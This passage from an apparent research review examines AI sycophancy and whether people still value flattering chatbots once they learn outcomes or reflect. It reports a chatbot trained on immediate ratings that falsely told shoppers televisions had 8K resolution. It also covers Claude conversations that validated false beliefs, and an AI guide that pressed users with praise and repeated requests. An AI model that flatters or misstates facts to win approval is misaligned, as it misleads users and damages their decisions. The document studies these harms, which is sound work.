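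Two hundred people then shopped with one version or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

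| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers liked both chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. With the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings had no detectable relationship to how well they had done. In one example from the paper, a chatbot trained this way wrongly said that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the other chatbot said that none of the options had it.

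This is good evidence that people's opinions of pleasing but false advice can change sharply once they learn the truth. It is weaker evidence about criticism, because a television's resolution has no bearing on a shopper's self-image. The shoppers also found out immediately, and beyond doubt, that the chatbot had misled them, whereas an entrepreneur whose business fails may blame the weather, the caterers or the economy rather than the chatbot's advice.

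Training on outcomes in shopping may also reduce flattery a little in other subjects. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the model scored 0.685 before any shopping training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on outcomes.

### Asking again two days later

Another method is to ask people about their own conversations again later. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot's reply at the time, and again when they opened an email on a related subject, which suggested they might have acted on the advice. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave both ratings for 71 conversations, about 44 hours apart on average.

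Trust fell 32 times and rose eight times, with an average drop of 0.38 on a five-point scale. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another said the repeated questions had made them notice how affirming the AI was, and decided not to give its feedback too much weight. That comes close to wanting less flattery after reflection, though not necessarily wanting criticism.

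These results are tentative. The researchers tested five kinds of rating, and only the change in trust was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). If the five tests were independent and nothing had really changed, there would still be about a 23 per cent chance of at least one significant result. Many first ratings may also have been so high that they could only fall. No comparison group rated replies twice without an email to prompt them. Most of the conversations the extension recorded were about homework.

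### Thumbs-up now, regret later

Anthropic has much more data, although it doesn't follow the same people over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could undermine users' judgement. In some, users risked forming false beliefs, often because Claude validated what they already thought. In others, users had Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions for them, or write their personal messages. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations studied.

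The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems were rated thumbs-up more often than average.

Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted on Claude's word, or adopted its moral judgements, in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But ratings stayed above average when there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and most of those users expressed no regret.

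The low ratings partly result from the method, because the researchers often used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases. The researchers also compared different conversations, so they can't show that anyone changed their mind about a reply they had once liked. And only some users rate conversations. But the contrast suggests that reflection has limits, since people can't regret a false belief while they still hold it. An entrepreneur who still thinks the budget is complete will still be glad the chatbot praised it.

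Preferring a reply that agrees with you isn't always a mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of people's preferences between AI replies. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the difference was often largest where agreeing was appropriate. People would probably stand by many of those choices on reflection.

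### Telling people that the AI flatters them

If people choose flattery because they mistake it for honesty, a warning should make them less likely to choose it. Many do seem to make that mistake. When Cheng and colleagues asked people for their thoughts on an AI they had used, 7 per cent of those who used the agreeable version volunteered that it was objective or fair, compared with 8 per cent of those who used the disapproving one.

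Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people. All of them discussed a real conflict from their own lives with the same chatbot, a version of GPT-4o told to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

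- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The same warning, plus a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table shows the effect sizes (*d*) for the two warnings, compared with no label.

| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
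|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.09 (could be chance) |
| Intention to make amends | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |

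A banner told people outright that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong, but it made them only slightly less inclined to return. The effect was −0.15, which means that the average person who saw the warning was less inclined to return than about 56 per cent of those who saw no label. If the warning had done nothing, that figure would be 50 per cent.

The warnings cast doubt on the chatbot's objectivity but didn't change people's feeling of being understood, which may explain why they had so little effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people who picked the agreeable chatbot after trying three were more likely than those who picked another to say that their choice understood them best. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that flattery influences people even when they recognise it as insincere.

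The warnings may have weakened the advice's influence slightly. One warning could plausibly have reduced people's belief that they were in the right by as much as 0.19, and the other by as much as 0.20. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an effect of 0.15, which the researchers had decided in advance was the smallest worth caring about.

The study also gave every participant the flattering chatbot and no alternative, so lower willingness to return could mean that they wanted a more critical AI, a neutral one, a friend's advice or nothing at all. The warnings were also general. After reading "This chatbot may flatter you," the entrepreneur could still think the chatbot was right about the lunch plan. A specific warning, such as "this review left out the drivers' wages," would prevent that.

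### Talking it through

A chatbot can also help people work out what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* tested this with 30 people and a system running on GPT-3.5. In the smaller of its two studies, participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare. In the larger study, participants watched a simulated character gather apples near other characters' orchards and said whether it was behaving respectfully, and why. The AI guessed which features of the behaviour mattered to them and suggested others they might have overlooked. After they responded, it asked about the cases it was least able to predict.

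Participants then judged 50 new cases. The AI predicted their judgements 9 to 12 per cent more accurately when it had the reflective conversation than when it had only their comments on examples. The conversation may have helped people explain what they already valued. But they judged the new cases afterwards, so it may also have led them to adopt some of the AI's suggestions.

Nobody asked these participants how they wanted an AI to treat their own work. In a similar conversation, the entrepreneur could comment on several reviews of other people's business plans and then be told what seemed to matter to them, such as whether a review pointed out a fault, how soon it did so, or whether it suggested a fix. This would probably produce a better instruction than "be honest".

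But an AI that guides reflection can also distort it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an AI guide from a randomised trial in which people reflected on their plans. Nearly half of the guide's requests for a decision included praise for one of the options, and it repeated one request in seven after the person had declined to choose. The people who got the most requests ended up the most doubtful about their plans. They may have been the least decided to begin with, but people randomly assigned to answer the same questions in a journal were not harmed in this way. A chatbot that flatters people is therefore a poor guide for someone deciding how much flattery they want.

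### Choosing candour in advance

People can also choose criticism before they need it. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) explains that ChatGPT applies a user's custom instructions to every conversation. Someone can write "be brutally honest" in those instructions while calm, and the request will still apply when they later submit a business plan.

Beshears and colleagues' earlier example showed that the same criticism can seem worthwhile a week ahead but not when it is about to arrive. So the entrepreneur might write the instruction on Sunday and delete it on Friday.

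Making the instruction harder to delete could prevent this, because the entrepreneur might then leave it alone. A delay would also work. If a deletion took effect only the next day, it wouldn't soften Friday's review, and the entrepreneur would have little reason to delete the instruction because they still want later reviews to be candid. But both measures would also hinder people with good reason to change their minds, such as someone recently bereaved who wants gentleness today.

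*Be Happy*, an article on the ethics of public policy, describes how people already manage themselves in this way, as when dieters avoid the confectionery aisle and put the biscuits on the top shelf. Critics of "nudges", policies that steer people's choices without forbidding any, argue that such policies take away chances to learn this self-management. A standing instruction leaves the decision with the user, which makes it easier to defend than a company's decision that everyone needs harsher feedback.

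There seem to be no published figures on how many people instruct chatbots to be blunt, or how many choose ChatGPT's "candid" setting. About 8 per cent of the Reddit discussion of flattery was about prompts and instructions for reducing it, but those users were already interested in the problem. OpenAI could learn more by checking its records for how many people ask for bluntness, how long they keep the instruction, and how often they delete it just after a harsh reply.

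The best evidence on whether people who want criticism in advance still value it once they get it comes from feedback between humans. In the live feedback experiment with friends, housemates and partners, most receivers wanted the criticism beforehand and found it about as valuable as they had expected. But they knew the topic in advance, and their critic was someone close to them.

Naveed and Fain assigned their objective chatbot at random, so its low ratings don't settle the question either. Someone who had asked for a candid chatbot might take its objections better, or might find them harder to take than they expected.

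### Should the later opinion count for more?

People who have had time to think may simply give more respectable answers. Most want to be seen as able to take criticism, just as many say in surveys that they value truthfulness. Keeping the choice private and then giving people the criticism they chose would reduce this problem, because anyone who asked for criticism to look good would have to sit through it.

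Even so, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* that asking people what they want influences what they come to want. They review evidence that people's preferences depend on how the options are worded and on whether people have to choose, rate or price them.

Luck also affects how people judge advice in hindsight. Suppose a lunch plan with a serious fault still has a 30 per cent chance of success. If 100 people launch it after a flattering review, about 30 will succeed and may thank the flatterer. Collecting many people's ratings reduces this problem, but people who heed a warning and don't launch never find out whether the plan would have failed, so they may give the critic too little credit. Liang and colleagues' experiment had the same limitation, because shoppers who didn't buy anything got no further information.

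Simulated outcomes could fill that gap. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes a chatbot's incentive to raise false hopes, as long as what the chatbot said doesn't affect the simulation. This makes simulation useful for training, but less useful to an entrepreneur deciding whether a critic was right, because the entrepreneur needs the simulation to be accurate.

The hardest objection is that nobody has shown why the later self should overrule the earlier one. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self should prevail. But the hurt the entrepreneur feels on Friday is real, and someone who has just lost their savings isn't necessarily thinking more clearly than someone who is about to invest them.

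Economists used to avoid this problem by assuming, as *Debiasing or regularisation?* explains, that each person's choices revealed one consistent set of preferences, which didn't depend on irrelevant details of the situation. Behavioural research undermined that assumption. *Be Happy* argues that if biases are as common as behavioural economists say, it is hard to identify the "true" preference that would remain without them.

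Kanwal and Tran's answer is to put limits on the AI instead of relying on one moment's preferences. Three of their limits bear on flattery. The first, reflective endorsement, requires that people not regret too much of what happened:

*D*(*τ*; *θ*<sub>T</sub>) ≤ *ε*

Here *τ* is the whole course of events, *θ*<sub>T</sub> is what the person wants at the end of it, *D* is how dissatisfied they are when they look back, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction allowed.

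A chatbot could meet this requirement by changing the user. After a year of praise, the entrepreneur might want nothing else and be glad to have had it. Bounded influence is meant to prevent that. It compares the person's preferences at each time *t* with what they would have been under some reference version of the AI. If Δ(*t*) is the gap between them, then:

Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every *t*

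Suppose the entrepreneur, using the reference version, would rate the importance of candour at 60 out of 100 in each of three months. With a flattering chatbot, the ratings are 58, 55 and 51. The gaps are 2, 5 and 9, for a total of 16. If the limits are 12 in total and 8 in any month, the chatbot exceeds both.

Epistemic integrity also rules out AI behavior that is expected to make people's factual beliefs less accurate, where those beliefs shape what they want. This applies to the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and felt no regret. It would also rule out a review that left the entrepreneur more convinced that the budget was complete, even if they were grateful for the review.

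These rules clarify the disagreement but don't settle it. Somebody still has to choose the limits, the reference version and when the person looks back. An entrepreneur might resent a harsh review after a day and be grateful for it after a year. Bounded influence could also restrict a good critic, since a chatbot that taught people to value criticism would be changing their preferences too. Kanwal and Tran accept that some influence is desirable, and suggest that an AI used in education might need to be compared with a human tutor.

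### An experiment that could answer the question

No published experiment seems to have offered people a choice with real consequences between an ordinary AI and a more critical one, both before and after reflection. Researchers could build one mostly from methods that already exist:

1. **Use work that matters.** Participants bring something of their own, such as a business plan or a job application, and independent experts list its faults. Conlon and Schwardmann note that flattery may have stronger effects in subjects tied to people's identity than in the decisions they tested.
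2. **Offer a choice.** Participants choose between Naveed and Fain's baseline and objective personas for a review of their work, with the objective one rewritten to match the baseline's warmth. A series of choices with different sums of money attached shows how much they would pay for candour, or to avoid it. They choose once for a review today and once for a review next week.
3. **Assign reflection at random.** Some participants see both personas' reviews of a stranger's work, along with the faults each one missed and what happened when the stranger used the advice. Others spend the same time on an unrelated task.
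4. **Offer the choice again.** The researchers then pick one choice at random from either round and carry it out, so participants have a reason to take every choice seriously.

Some participants should make only the later choices, because people who have already chosen may repeat their answer to be consistent. The examples should include sound plans as well as faulty ones, and cases where the critic was wrong, so that the exercise doesn't simply promote criticism.

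The results would need careful interpretation:

| Change in what people would pay for candour | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Rises for today and for next week, but only after reflection | Reflection increases demand for criticism |
| Rises for next week only | People want criticism but still dread it, so a standing instruction could help |
| Rises equally without reflection | Time or practice made the difference |
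| Falls after reflection | People had overestimated how useful the criticism would be |

Detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would take about 700 people per group, as many as Ibrahim and colleagues recruited for each of their labels. The researchers should also return a few months later, once participants know how their plans or applications turned out, and offer them the same choice for their next piece of work. Some participants will have ignored good criticism and succeeded, and others will have followed it and failed, so the researchers should compare the full randomly assigned groups rather than rely on striking individual cases.
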